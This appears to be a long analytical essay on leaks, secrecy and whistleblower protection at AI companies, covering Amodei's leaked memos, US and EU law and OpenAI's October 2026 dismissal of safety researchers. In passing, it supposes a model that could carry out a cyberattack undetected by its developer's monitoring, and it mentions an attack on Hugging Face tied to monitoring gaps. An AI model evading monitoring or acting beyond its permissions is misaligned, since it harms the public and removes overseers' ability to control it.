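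### The arithmetic of size

Leaks become likelier as a company grows, even if its employees are as trustworthy as ever. If *n* people read a message and each independently leaks it with probability *p*, the chance of at least one leak is

1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*.

With *p* at 0.1%, meaning that only one reader in a thousand would leak a given message, the results are as follows.

| Readers | Chance of at least one leak |
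|---|---|
| 100 | 10% |
| 770 (OpenAI's staff in November 2023) | 54% |
| 3,000 | 95% |

A chief executive who wrote freely to 100 people could expect most messages to stay private, but almost every message would leak by the time the company had 3,000 employees.

Amodei's experience suggests that 0.1% is much too high for Anthropic. If he had sent 50 long messages to about 2,000 people by March 2026, about 43 of the messages would have leaked at that rate. For only two to leak, *p* would have to be about 0.002%, or one reader in 50,000. The figure of 50 messages is a guess, and Heath could count only published leaks, but even a large error in either number would leave *p* well below 0.1%.

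The formula also assumes that readers decide independently, and political division breaks that assumption. A contested message makes many readers angry at once. Say 3,000 people read a routine message and each has a 0.002% chance of leaking it. The chance of a leak is about 6%. Now suppose that another message infuriates 1,000 of those readers and raises their individual chance to 0.1%, while the other 2,000 stay as they were. The chance of a leak becomes

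1 − (0.99998^2,000 × 0.999^1,000) ≈ 65%.

If one message in ten is this contentious, we would expect about five routine messages and six or seven contentious ones to leak for every 100 sent. More than half of the messages the public sees would be contentious, compared with a tenth of those employees read. Anyone who judges a company by its leaks will therefore tend to overestimate how divided it is.

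Other things can also change how likely each reader is to leak a message. A leaker is harder to identify among 3,000 readers than among ten, so a large audience may make each person more willing to leak. Reporters also value a message more when it concerns a story already in the news, and they will call more employees to ask for it. Those calls can produce a leak even at a company where everyone agrees.

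### The message about Gulf investment

On 20 July 2025, Amodei told Anthropic's staff on Slack that the company would seek investment from the United Arab Emirates and Qatar. *Anthropic to Seek Gulf state Investments* (Oladimeji, 2025) quotes him as writing that the Middle East had "easily $100B or more" in capital, and that without it Anthropic would find it "substantially harder to stay on the frontier". He admitted that the investment would enrich "dictators", but thought "No bad person should ever benefit from our success" was "a pretty difficult principle to run a business on". The American Bazaar reports that he wanted to keep the investment narrow and purely financial.

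WIRED obtained the message. The Decoder's *Anthropic’s CEO admits compromising with authoritarian regimes to secure AI funding* contrasted it with Amodei's earlier argument that democracies should set the terms on which powerful AI enters the world. Anthropic had turned down Saudi money the year before on national security grounds. An employee who remembered those positions might have leaked the message to correct the company's public image or to stop an investment they opposed.

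The leak mainly hurt Anthropic's reputation. *Anthropic Opens Door to Gulf Investment* (Kurko, 2025) called the plan an "ethical reversal", and Futurism's *So Much for Ethical AI* accused Amodei of ignoring his conscience for money. Part of that damage came from the decision itself, which Anthropic would eventually have had to announce. Qatar's sovereign wealth fund still joined a $13 billion funding round that September.

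The first leak did not visibly change how Amodei wrote to staff. A few weeks before the second, when Anthropic had 2,500 employees, he told the Dwarkesh Podcast that a company of people who trust each other can be "entirely unfiltered". Fortune (2026) reported that he still used his Slack channel to answer employees' questions and share his thoughts during the week.

### The memo about the Pentagon

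Amodei sent staff a 1,600-word memo on 27 February 2026, within hours of both Trump's order to drop Anthropic and OpenAI's announcement of its own Pentagon deal. The memo went to more than 2,000 people, according to The Decoder. In it, he called OpenAI's approach "safety theater", Sam Altman's public statements "straight up lies" and OpenAI's employees "gullible" (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic CEO apologizes for leaked memo calling OpenAI staff ‘gullible’*).

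Amodei also explained in the memo why he thought the government was targeting Anthropic. One reason was that "We haven't given dictator-style praise to Trump (while Sam has)", quoted by Peers in *Anthropic CEO’s Candid Comments Imperil Chances of a Compromise*. Others were Anthropic's support for AI regulation and its frankness about job losses, according to Futurism's *Agnus Amodei*. The Information made the memo public on 4 March. Albergotti summarised it as calling Trump a petty dictator, but the quoted line is milder and mainly attacks Altman.

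Reporters quickly concluded that the leak had hurt Anthropic. The Information wrote that the memo had "derailed talks" with the Pentagon, and Axios' *Anthropic CEO apologizes for leaked memo criticizing Trump* (2026) said it had put them in jeopardy. Albergotti's sources said the White House had been looking for a way to calm the dispute, and that the memo encouraged a furious administration to go through with the supply chain designation.

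The dates don't fully support this last claim. Pete Hegseth announced the designation on 27 February and made his formal determination on 3 March, the day before the memo appeared, so the leak can't have caused that decision.

The leak of the memo may have prevented a settlement between Anthropic and the Pentagon that would have reversed the decision. Emil Michael, the Pentagon's negotiator, emailed Amodei on 4 March that he thought they were "very close" and asked for a small change of wording. The Information published the memo 17 minutes later. By 6 March Michael had announced that there was no active negotiation. This is fairly good evidence that the leak did harm, but the two sides had already fallen out over a few words, and the Pentagon had just signed a designation, so it may not have been as close to a deal as Michael's email implied.

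Amodei apologised on 5 March in *Where things stand with the Department of War* (Amodei, 2026). He said that the memo's tone did not reflect his "careful or considered views" and that its assessment was out of date. He denied that Anthropic had leaked the memo or asked anyone else to. He did not withdraw any specific criticism of OpenAI's contract.

The memo also offended people who had sided with Anthropic. Nolan notes that many of the OpenAI employees whom Amodei called gullible had signed letters supporting his limits on military use. But the memo can't have offended everyone, because staff at OpenAI and Google DeepMind signed the court brief supporting Anthropic only five days after the leak.

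There is no sign that a political division at Anthropic produced this leak. Amodei was criticising outsiders, and his staff appear to have supported the refusal. The leaker might have disliked his tone, or admired the memo and wanted more people to read it. Or a recipient might have shown it to a friend who passed it on.

Albergotti thought that the memo was bound to leak and that it told employees little they didn't already know. He was right about the leak, given the intense public interest, even though most of Amodei's messages stayed private. His claim that employees learned little is less convincing. OpenAI said it had won the same protections that Anthropic had demanded, so Anthropic's employees had good reason to ask why their company had walked away. Heath found detailed reasons in the memo for Amodei's failure to reach a deal, and Amodei could have given those reasons without the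 insults.

Amodei also kept writing to staff after the second leak. In November 2026, the *Washington Post* article quoted by Slashdot described him as leading through essays and "long memos posted in Slack". Outsiders cannot judge whether he now writes more carefully, because those memos have not leaked.

### What companies do about leaks

The simplest precaution is to tell fewer people. With *p* at 0.1%, cutting a message's audience from 3,000 to 100 lowers the chance of a leak from 95% to 10%. Amodei did something like this at OpenAI, according to 凤凰网's *Anthropic创始人的“抽象”B面* (2026), a translation of a profile in The Information. At a time when OpenAI still encouraged staff to share research, he pushed for reviews of "information hazards" and kept much of his team's code and many of its Slack channels private. He wrote memos on a computer with no network connection and gave colleagues printed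 copies.

After a leak, a company can check who opened, copied or printed the document, but this doesn't narrow the list of suspects much if the whole staff read it. The company can prepare for that by sending each person a slightly different version. If the wording can take one of two forms in each of twelve places, there are 4,096 (2^12) possible versions, enough to give every employee at a company of 3,000 a different one. Elon Musk has said that Tesla once identified a leaker by varying whether one or two spaces followed each sentence. Reporters can defeat the method by paraphrasing. An investigation may also frighten employees who have done nothing wrong.

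Dismissals, such as those at OpenAI in October 2026, show other employees that they could lose their jobs for leaking. They may also make employees afraid to make disclosures that the law allows.

Executives can also write as though outsiders will read every message. Of these measures, only this one helps when an internal document becomes public without a leak. For example, the *Post* found a 2022 memo by Amodei in court records. In it, he estimated a 20 to 30% chance that artificial general intelligence would destroy humanity or permanently stunt it. When executives write this guardedly, though, employees get the same careful phrases as everyone else, the "corpo speak" Amodei wanted to avoid.

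### The case for secrecy

An AI company has stronger reasons for secrecy than most businesses. The weights of a frontier model, the numbers that determine how it behaves, can be copied like any other file. Anyone who stole them could run the model without its developer's safeguards. A new training method may be even easier to steal, because an engineer can describe the central idea in one paragraph on Slack. The company can't take either back once a hostile government has it.

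Open internal channels make this sort of theft easier. Founded describes the long posts and replies at Anthropic as "a running archive" of the company's internal debates. Both a new employee and a spy could learn a great deal from such an archive. The formula for leaks also applies to hacked accounts. If each of 3,000 employees has a 0.1% chance of losing control of an account in a given year, there is a 95% chance that an attacker gets into at least one. If every account can read everything, the attacker can then read everything too. Amodei's disconnected computer at OpenAI was a precaution against remote hacking, according to The Information.

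People who think AI is extremely dangerous should find this argument especially convincing. Amodei wrote in the 2022 memo that truly capable AI seemed "more powerful/dangerous than nuclear weapons". Anyone who believes that should want at least the precautions of a weapons laboratory, including some that make work less pleasant. A leak meant to warn the public about a dangerous capability could also teach someone how to reproduce it.

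Confidentiality also protects dissent. An engineer can write bluntly on Slack that a product isn't ready because only colleagues will read it. If that thread appears in a newspaper, the engineer may face anger from customers as well as a manager, and other people will hesitate to write anything similar. A series of leaks could easily reduce open argument within the company, even if the employees responsible wanted more of it.

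### What staff lose

Employees can't object to a decision they don't know about. If Amodei had discussed the Gulf investment with only a few executives, his staff would probably have learned about it only after the deal was done. The Slack message gave them weeks to challenge his reasons. Google's staff had less time, since their letter against the Pentagon agreement came only hours before the company signed it.

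Sharing a plan with more staff makes a leak more likely, but it also makes mistakes easier to catch. Suppose each reader has a 0.1% chance of noticing a serious flaw in the plan and telling someone. The chance that at least one reader does so is 95% with 3,000 readers and 10% with 100. Narrowing access to prevent leaks therefore reduces the expected number of leaks and of these objections in the same proportion.

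A company can do better by choosing the 100 readers carefully. If they know the subject well and each has a 2% chance of catching the flaw, there is an 87% chance that at least one of them will catch it, and the risk of a leak remains low. But the executives who choose the readers may leave out people who disagree with them, partly because those people seem most likely to leak. The chosen readers could then miss objections that a divided workforce would have raised.

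Leo Szilard, the physicist who conceived the nuclear chain reaction, argued for secrecy and later had his own dissent kept secret. The Information reports that Amodei identifies with Szilard, who appears in a history of the atomic bomb that is popular at Anthropic. In 1939 Szilard urged other physicists to stop publishing research that might help Germany build a bomb. In July 1945 he organised a petition by about 70 Manhattan Project scientists against using the bomb on Japan without first giving it a chance to surrender. The army classified the petition, and it apparently never reached President Truman.

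AI companies can avoid some of this conflict by treating technical secrets differently from policy. Very few employees need to see a model's weights, and an employee can judge whether the company should sell to the Pentagon without knowing how it trained the model. Negotiations are harder to handle this way, because staff need to know the proposed terms before the company signs, when a leak could also do the most damage. A company could give all its staff the general terms and let a smaller group, including some known critics, read the draft contract. Thousands of people could still leak the general terms, but these would be much less useful to the other side than the company's private assessment of what it was willing to give up.

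## Whistleblowing, dismissals and the law

American law usually protects an employee who sends an internal safety report to the state attorney general, but not one who sends the same report to a newspaper. Protection depends mostly on who received the warning, what kind of wrong it described and what job the employee did, and less on whether the report is true and important.

Suppose a researcher in San Francisco helps train her company's next model. She sees test results suggesting that the model could carry out a serious cyberattack on its own, and that the company's monitoring would not detect the attack. The company has told the public that its monitoring works. On Sunday she writes on X that her employer is about to release a model it can't control, and on Monday the company fires her.

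Employment in California is "at will", so her employer can dismiss her for any reason the law doesn't forbid, or for no reason. The First Amendment doesn't help her, because it restrains the government, not private employers. Anthropic could accuse the Pentagon of punishing its speech, but Anthropic's staff can't bring the same claim against Anthropic. She therefore needs a statute that covers her case.

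### California's SB 53

SB 53, California's law on frontier AI safety, took effect in January 2026. It forbids AI companies from punishing certain employees for reporting a specific and substantial danger to the public from a "catastrophic" risk, defined as a risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. Sayidali, Ganz and Koch (2026) argue in *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* that this threshold is too high. An employee's warning that a model would kill 20 people would not meet it. An employee who had foreseen the attack on Hugging Face would have had to argue that it pointed to something much worse.

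SB 53 also protects employees who report that the company has broken the act, which forbids materially false statements about catastrophic risk. The researcher's company has said publicly that its monitoring works, so reporting that statement as false may give her a stronger complaint than reporting the danger.

But she didn't report to anyone listed in SB 53. The law protects reports to the attorney general, to a federal authority, to a manager or to a colleague with the power to investigate, but not a post on X, even if the risk is catastrophic.

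The law may also not cover her job. It applies to employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents, which probably leaves out someone who trains models. Winshell (2025) reported in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* that late amendments had narrowed who was eligible.

An older state law, section 1102.5 of the Labor Code, partly fills this gap. It protects any employee who reports a suspected violation of law to the government or a manager. Because SB 53 made certain false statements about AI risk illegal, the older law would probably protect a researcher outside the safety team who reported one. Her report would still have to concern a suspected violation, whereas New York also protects employees who report a danger that breaks no law.

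A safety researcher fired after reporting to the attorney general would only have to show in court that her report probably contributed to her dismissal. The company would then need clear and convincing evidence that it would have fired her anyway.

### The European rules

European Union law comes closer to protecting the post itself. The EU's 2019 Whistleblower Directive covers employees, contractors, job applicants and former staff who report breaches of EU law in many fields. Since 2 August 2026 it has also covered reports of breaches of the AI Act, which requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to assess and reduce serious risks. A company that ignores such a risk can therefore be breaking the law in the EU when it wouldn't be in the United States.

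If the researcher worked in Dublin, she could complain to the authorities without telling her employer first. The EU's AI Office has run an anonymous channel for such complaints since November 2025. She could go public if the authorities took no appropriate action, normally within three months. She could also go public immediately if she had reasonable grounds to believe the breach posed an imminent or manifest danger to the public. Her Sunday post might qualify, though she would have to persuade a court that the release was close and the danger serious.

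An employee in San Francisco can also report to the EU's AI Office, because the AI Act applies to any company that sells its models in Europe. It is much less clear that European employment protections could save that employee's job. Google DeepMind's London staff are outside the EU too. British law protects employees who report a danger to health or safety, even if the danger breaks no law, but it sets strict conditions for protecting those who tell the public.

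### The federal bill

No federal law specifically protects AI employees. In May 2025, Senator Chuck Grassley, a Republican from Iowa, introduced the AI Whistleblower Protection Act, which would protect reports of a "substantial and specific" danger to public health, public safety or national security, with no threshold of 50 casualties. Federal employees have had protection on similar terms for decades, and Sayidali and colleagues note that courts have not required a catastrophe before someone may speak up.

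In June 2026 Grassley and Chris Coons, a Democrat from Delaware, proposed nearly identical protections as an amendment to the annual defence bill, which Congress almost always passes. Their version also covers contractors. The Senate Armed Services Committee (2026) released the negotiated text of the bill on 8 December, but its announcement doesn't mention the amendment. Until someone confirms that the amendment survived the negotiations, AI employees can't count on this protection.

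The bill would not have protected the researcher from being fired either, because it covers reports to managers, regulators, law enforcement and Congress, but not to the public.

### Securities law after Anthropic's flotation

Anthropic's staff gained protection under the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 when the company's shares began trading on 19 November 2026. The act forbids listed companies to retaliate against employees who report suspected fraud against shareholders. Staff at Alphabet and Meta already had this protection. In *Murray v. UBS* (2024), the Supreme Court held that employees don't have to prove that their employer meant to retaliate, only that their report contributed to their dismissal or other unfavorable treatment.

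The law covers deceiving investors, so it does not apply merely because a model is dangerous. Suppose the researcher worked at Anthropic and the company had told investors that its monitoring would catch a particular kind of attack. If she reasonably believed that this was false and that investors would care, she could report it under the law to her manager or to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). Her case would be weaker if the company's statement had been vaguer, because courts often treat general promises, such as Dario Amodei's to take "as long as is necessary", as too imprecise to mislead anyone.

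Sarbanes-Oxley doesn't protect the Sunday post either. Two Boeing auditors gave a Seattle newspaper information about the company's internal controls, and in 2011 a federal appeals court that covers California ruled that the act didn't protect disclosures to the media.

The Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 adds a financial reward. If a tip leads to penalties of more than $1 million, the SEC can pay the person who sent it 10 to 30% of the money collected. Such rewards seem to work. Alexander Dyck, Adair Morse and Luigi Zingales examined 216 corporate frauds in *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?* (2010). Employees exposed 41% of the frauds in health care, where whistleblowers can often claim a share of recovered government money, and 14% of those in other industries. Other differences between the industries could explain some of that gap. But 82% of the whistleblowing employees identified by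 name in the study said that they had lost their jobs, resigned under pressure or had their duties significantly changed.

Whether a report has any protection depends heavily on where the employee sends it.

| Law | Report to a manager | Report to the authorities | Public post |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53, for staff who manage risk | Yes | Yes | No |
| California's general law, for suspected violations | Yes | Yes | No |
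| EU directive, for staff in the EU | Yes | Yes | Sometimes |
| Sarbanes-Oxley, for investor fraud at listed companies | Yes | Yes | No |
| Dodd-Frank, for violations of securities law | Only if the employee has also told the SEC | Yes, if to the SEC | No |
| AI Whistleblower Protection Act, if Congress passes it | Yes | Yes | No |

### Politics and collective complaints

The researcher might do better to argue that her post was political. Sections 1101 and 1102 of California's Labor Code forbid employers to control employees' political activities or to influence them by threatening dismissal. The state's Supreme Court read "political activity" broadly in a 1979 case about gay rights, so the term covers campaigning for a cause as well as supporting a party. If she had asked her followers to support a bill on AI testing, the company could not lawfully fire her for it.

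Her employer could still say that it fired her for revealing confidential test results. A court would then have to decide which reason was the real one, and that would be difficult if the same post contained both. She would have a much stronger case if she had left out the results.

These sections clearly cover the OpenAI employees who gave money to oppose Greg Brockman's super PAC, as well as a Republican engineer who donates to Donald Trump. But the law restrains only employers, so it gives that engineer no remedy when coworkers stop inviting them to lunch. Many other states have no equivalent law for private companies.

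Federal labour law, which James Damore invoked against Google, protects collective complaints about working conditions even without a union. It doesn't cover supervisors, so it may exclude some senior researchers who lead teams. It also generally doesn't cover attacks on an employer's product. In 1953 the Supreme Court upheld the dismissal of technicians at a television station in Charlotte, North Carolina, who had handed out leaflets during a contract dispute that attacked the station's programmes but didn't mention the dispute.

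The researcher's post looks a lot like those leaflets. If she and several colleagues had instead complained that managers were making them approve tests they had no time to finish, they would have been describing their own working conditions, even though the safety problem could be the same.

### Non-disparagement agreements and the "Right to Warn"

Until 2024, OpenAI's exit paperwork did more than the gaps in the law to keep its former employees quiet. Departing employees had to sign a non-disparagement agreement, a promise never to criticise the company, or risk losing shares they had already earned. Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher on OpenAI's governance team, refused to sign although he stood to lose nearly $2 million. Vox revealed the terms in May 2024. OpenAI then said it would not cancel anyone's vested shares and released former employees from the agreement, unless the company had also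 promised not to criticise them.

OpenAI had dismissed Leopold Aschenbrenner, a researcher on its safety team, in April. *OpenAI #8*, by Mowshowitz, relays his account in detail. He said that he had given board members a memo criticising the company's security, and that an official later told him the memo was why he had received "a firing and not a warning". The main official reason was a leak. About six months earlier, Aschenbrenner had shared a brainstorming document with outside researchers, and OpenAI considered part of it confidential. The company later told the *New York Times* that his security concerns had not led to his dismissal.

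OpenAI may have had a genuine complaint about the document and also have punished him more severely because of the memo. If SB 53 had existed then, that could have been enough for him to win, since he would only have needed to show that the memo contributed to his dismissal. OpenAI could still have won by proving that it would have fired him for the leak alone.

On 4 June 2024, 11 current and former OpenAI employees and two from Google DeepMind published "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence", which VentureBeat reprinted in full. They argued that confidentiality agreements stopped them from describing the risks they saw, and that ordinary whistleblower laws did not help because many of those risks were not yet illegal. They asked AI companies to accept four commitments.

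| Request | Progress by December 2026 |
|---|---|
| Don't ban criticism about risks, or take away earned pay because of it | Largely met at OpenAI. Anthropic said in July 2024 that it would not enforce such clauses against people raising safety concerns |
| Give staff an anonymous way to reach the board, regulators and an independent expert body | Partly met, mostly by law. SB 53 requires large developers to run an anonymous internal channel, and the EU runs its own |
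| Support open criticism, as long as it protects trade secrets | Disputed. Several senior researchers have criticised their companies freely, but three people say OpenAI fired them for less |
| Don't punish staff who reveal confidential information about risks after other channels have failed | Not met by any known company policy. EU law comes closest |

OpenAI responded at the time by pointing to its anonymous "integrity hotline", according to Axios' *OpenAI insiders' call* (2024). A company-run hotline is of little use to an employee who thinks the company's leaders are the problem. A letter published by the Office of Senator Schatz noted that OpenAI required its suppliers to have strict non-retaliation policies, and asked whether it followed such policies itself.

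The most important unmet request is the last one. A company could reasonably refuse it, because employees would judge for themselves when the other channels had failed, and some would do so too soon. The European rule limits this problem by giving the authorities a deadline.

### The October 2026 dismissals

On 1 October 2026 the *Wall Street Journal* reported that OpenAI had dismissed three people who worked on safety. Tomek Korbak had been the technical contact for METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. OpenAI had let METR and Redwood Research, another research group, examine internal records of the attack on Hugging Face. Mikita Balesni had worked on OpenAI's own investigation of the attack, and had worked with other companies on keeping advanced models open to human monitoring. Jasmine Wang was a program manager on the safety team, according to *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over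 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (Forlini, 2026). She had coined the term "pacing", which the July petition used.

OpenAI said the three had "mishandled sensitive information outside established company procedures". They gave their own accounts on X a week later.

Korbak wrote that OpenAI's head of safety had called him into a meeting and said the company no longer trusted him. A security guard then took his badge and walked him out. He said the only reason he was given, verbally, was how he had communicated with METR, but he also said "Talking to METR was my job".

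Balesni wrote that someone on his exit call accused him of "speaking too much to third party safety organizations", which he took to mean leaking. He denied ever sharing the company's intellectual property and called the stated grounds a pretext.

Wang, by contrast, said OpenAI had fired her for getting into an executive's email. She said the company had given her access for recruiting, and that she had asked the IT department to remove it when she no longer needed it, but IT never did.

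The three also published a four-page letter to OpenAI's safety leaders on 8 October. They wrote that dismissals "executed and communicated so abruptly" were "chilling the open culture OpenAI has prized in the past". They asked the company to keep working with outside evaluators, preserve people's ability to monitor its models, and let its safety researchers talk openly with researchers elsewhere. They feared OpenAI would use their dismissal as an excuse to cut METR off. They also denied being the source of an article in The Information about whether the company could monitor its latest model.

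OpenAI answered the next day that "a thorough investigation" had found clear violations, according to CBS News' *OpenAI defends firing AI safety researchers over alleged "breach of trust"* (2026). ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026) quotes the company as saying that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". OpenAI also gave reporters an internal memo in which a research leader "strongly" agreed with the letter's recommendations and wrote, "We do not terminate employees for raising concerns". NPR's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026) reports that OpenAI accused each of the three of more than one violation. METR declined to comment.

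Later that month, reports emerged that OpenAI had checked the three employees' personal phones and found Signal chats with Ryan Greenblatt, then a researcher at Redwood, in which they had turned on disappearing messages. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Signal Chats* (2026) reports that the company suspected them of leaking model designs, and that it had recently faced another security scare, when police arrested an OpenAI engineer for allegedly bugging an executive meeting room. If that is right, it could explain why the company was quick to suspect its staff, but it isn't evidence against these three.

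On 29 October Representative Greg Casar of Texas and 19 other House Democrats sent Sam Altman 11 sets of questions. According to *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’* (Constantin, 2026), they asked what the three people OpenAI fired had shared, with whom, and why that was a reason to fire them. They also asked OpenAI to promise not to fire anyone for sharing safety information. The deadline was 13 November, but it isn't known whether OpenAI answered.

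### What neither side has documented

OpenAI says the three broke rules and mishandled information, but it hasn't published the rules or identified the information or who received it. It also hasn't said how it came to check their personal phones or whether they agreed. Its descriptions of the misconduct differ. It told Fortune of a pattern of violations without linking the dismissals to METR, but told NPR that the mishandling "went beyond" the work with an outside evaluator, which implies that the mishandling included that work.

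The three haven't documented their side much better. Korbak says the company put nothing about his dismissal in writing. Wang hasn't published her request to the IT department, which would be strong evidence if it exists, though she may no longer have access to it. The disappearing messages don't establish whether the chats were innocent, because many people who work on security use that setting routinely, and so would someone leaking secrets.

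They may agree on some of the facts. The three said in their letter that Balesni had taken care to remove sensitive details from materials before sharing them. He evidently did share some materials, so part of the dispute could be over what counts as sensitive. An engineer might consider the general idea behind a monitoring method harmless, while a security team might think a competitor could use it. Redwood was also helping with an investigation that OpenAI had authorised, so some contact between their staff was to be expected. It is unclear whether Greenblatt was among those allowed to see internal records.

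The best test would be to compare OpenAI's treatment of the three with its treatment of other employees who did the same things. If it has dismissed salespeople or engineers for keeping access to an inbox or using disappearing messages with outsiders, its explanation is much more believable. If it usually gives a warning, the safety work probably influenced the dismissals. House Democrats asked a similar question about whether the company had fired others who raised concerns or talked to safety groups.

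Aschenbrenner's case looks similar, since OpenAI also accused him of sharing something with outside researchers. The similarity makes a pretext only slightly more likely, because safety researchers who work with outsiders have more opportunities to break confidentiality rules than other employees do, and an honest company would also dismiss some of them for it. Sayidali and colleagues describe another disputed case, in which OpenAI fired a senior safety executive in January 2026, weeks after she had objected to a product launch. The company said that she had discriminated against a male employee, which she denies, and that her departure was unrelated to her concerns.

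The three have an uncertain legal case. Their jobs plausibly make them covered employees under SB 53, but its list of protected recipients does not include METR or Redwood. They would need to show that they had also raised a qualifying danger or violation with a manager or the authorities, and that this contributed to their dismissal. None of them is known to have sued. A lawsuit would probably force both sides to produce documents, unless the case went to private arbitration.

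The House Democrats who support the three researchers have also used a label that doesn't fit perfectly, calling them "apparent whistleblowers" whom OpenAI fired "for sharing information with an outside AI safety group". The three say they shared nothing confidential. If so, OpenAI may have fired them unfairly, but for doing their jobs or for a minor breach rather than for exposing wrongdoing.

The dismissals probably made people more cautious, as the three claim. Wang warned on X that anyone who raised concerns "could be next, without being told why", and staff who can't tell why a colleague was dismissed have good reason to avoid anything that might have been the cause. But in November, Mills still found many insiders at OpenAI and Anthropic who were willing to describe their fears anonymously.

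In *OpenAI's safety firings raise awkward questions*, Nolan (2026) concludes more broadly that AI companies alone currently decide what the public learns about their safety incidents. This is slightly too strong, because SB 53 and the AI Act require companies to report some serious incidents to the authorities. But the authorities don't have to publish the details, and outside investigators such as METR see only what the company shows them. If employees become reluctant to talk to those investigators, the public loses one of its few independent sources.

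### Whether people dismiss warnings from the other camp

Political division could weaken whistleblowing even if companies never punished anyone. If the people who receive an employee's report of a danger treat it as a move by the faction that wants to slow AI down, they may never check whether it is true.

Platformer's *What aren’t the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* (2024) predicted this reaction to "Right to Warn", calling the letter a "Rorschach test" in which readers who feared AI would see confirmation and sceptics would see more alarm without evidence. Nobody seems to have tested the columnist's guess on AI whistleblowers, but experiments on other subjects suggest it was a good one.

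In *Cultural Cognition of Scientific Consensus* (2011), Dan Kahan, Hank Jenkins-Smith and Donald Braman showed people the credentials of an invented climate scientist and an extract from his book. When he argued that climate change was a serious danger, 88% of people with egalitarian and communal values called him a trustworthy and knowledgeable expert, compared with 23% of those who favoured hierarchy and individualism. Both groups saw the same qualifications. Climate change had been a partisan issue for years, so the gap should be smaller for AI, at least while Republicans and Democrats still disagree among themselves about it.

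Adam Berinsky (2017), in *Rumors and Health Care Reform*, tested ways of correcting the false rumour that Barack Obama's health law would create "death panels". A denial from a Republican, who had no political reason to defend the law, could make people more willing to reject the rumour, regardless of their own politics. The equivalent in AI would be a warning that a model is too dangerous to release from an engineer known for mocking safety fears.

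It isn't always biased to believe that engineer more readily. Suppose a legislator thinks there is a 10% chance that a certain model is dangerous. A researcher who has long wanted a pause would issue a warning with 80% probability if the model were dangerous and 40% if it weren't. For the sceptical engineer, the figures are 30% and 2%. The researcher's warning should raise the legislator's estimate to

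(0.1 × 0.8) ÷ (0.1 × 0.8 + 0.9 × 0.4) ≈ 18%.

The engineer's warning should raise it to about 63%. The legislator has done nothing wrong by treating two identical warnings very differently. Giving the researcher's warning less weight out of dislike for the pause camp would be partisan discounting, and so would refusing to look at the test results because of who sent them.

Test results would also make the researcher's views matter much less, because other experts could check the results. But the law protects employees most when they give documents privately to the authorities and least when they publish them, so a careful employee who wants to warn the public will post an opinion and leave out the evidence. Platformer complained that the 2024 letter had few specifics, but noted that the signatories' agreements might have forbidden them from giving more. Without specifics, readers have to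 judge such a letter mostly by what they already think of the signatories.

Politics may also affect how officials respond to whistleblowers. The president has called demands for a slowdown a "HOAX", so a federal official may not be eager to investigate a warning from someone who signed a petition about the pace of AI development. An employee who expects that reaction might go to California's attorney general instead, or say nothing. This is plausible, but there are no public figures on how often federal or state officials act on reports from AI staff.

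Support for AI whistleblowers has not split neatly along party lines. The 20 members of Congress who wrote to OpenAI about the dismissals were all Democrats, and the progressive outlet Common Dreams quickly took up the case in *'Looks Like They're Firing Whistleblowers'* (2026). But a Republican introduced the main federal bill to protect AI whistleblowers, and a Democrat joined him in trying to add it to the defence bill. Politicians may find it easier to agree on a general right to report danger than on whether a particular person was justified in using it.

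Managers inside a company can dismiss a warning in the same way, but a company can also disregard a good warning when its staff aren't politically divided. According to the House Democrats' letter, which cites the *New York Times*, two OpenAI employees told executives months before the Hugging Face attack that the company wasn't properly monitoring its newest models during tests. The executives replied that testing had to move quickly so that the models could ship on time. Their reason was apparently commercial, and nothing in the published account shows that they ignored the warning because of who made it.

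Better evidence should start to appear in 2027, when California's attorney general must begin publishing yearly anonymised summaries of the reports that employees of AI companies make under SB 53.

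## How norms of open argument change as a company grows

About forty people worked in Anthropic's office when Ivan Vendrov joined in the autumn of 2022. In *Some Memories of Early Anthropic* (2026), he recalls someone saying at lunch that they were all there because they worried about AI destroying humanity. A teammate replied that some of them just wanted to build cool things. After an awkward pause, the conversation moved on.

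*Inside Anthropic's culture clash* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Anthropic had more than 5,000 employees by November 2026. Colleagues at a company that size can still disagree about why they are there, but most of them will never get to know each other.

### What growth does to a conversation

A company of *n* people has *n*(*n* − 1)/2 possible pairs of colleagues. That is 780 pairs for 40 people, 4,950 for 100, about 4.5 million for 3,000 and 12.5 million for 5,000. The number of colleagues each person can get to know grows much more slowly, if at all.

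Say that each employee can know 150 colleagues well. At a company of 100, everyone knows everyone. At a company of 3,000, each person knows about 5% of the others. Ten people arguing in a Slack thread make up 45 pairs, and if they came from random parts of the larger company, only about two of those pairs would know each other. (Real threads attract people from the same team, so the true number is higher.)

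A colleague who knows you will probably take "this plan is reckless" as your usual bluntness, but a stranger may take it as contempt and complain to human resources. As a company grows and strangers outnumber acquaintances, it has more reason to write rules about what people may say and to pay someone to enforce them.

Debate also takes up more working time as a company grows. If everyone spends ten minutes reading a heated thread, that adds up to about 17 hours at a company of 100 and about 830 hours, or 21 working weeks, at a company of 5,000. A good objection can be worth far more than that, especially at a company whose mistakes affect millions of people. But managers can see the lost hours immediately and may not see the objection's value for years.

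New employees also have more varied reasons for joining. Nolan reports that most of Anthropic's early staff came from the AI safety community. The company had 2,500 employees in February 2026, so at least half of its staff in late November had joined in the previous nine months. They had not taken part in the arguments that shaped the company's habits, and some had presumably come for the pay.

### Google's long retreat from open debate

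Google has the longest record of trying to keep debate open in a very large company. Employees could join thousands of internal mailing lists about work and many other subjects. The founders, Larry Page and Sergey Brin, took questions at a weekly all-staff meeting called TGIF, and staff voted on which ones they most wanted answered.

Google's habits of open argument survived long after most employees no longer knew each other. The company had about 3,000 staff at the end of 2004, the year it went public, and about 20,000 five years later. Executives began to restrict debate in 2019, when its parent, Alphabet, had more than 100,000 employees.

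By then Google's executives had reasons besides the company's size. Google had been through disputes over James Damore's memo and Project Maven. In November 2018, about 20,000 employees walked out over the company's treatment of executives accused of sexual harassment. In August 2019, a comment published by The Information described unprecedented pressure from employees on both the left and the right. Executives therefore had to deal with staff who were angry at each other as well as at them.

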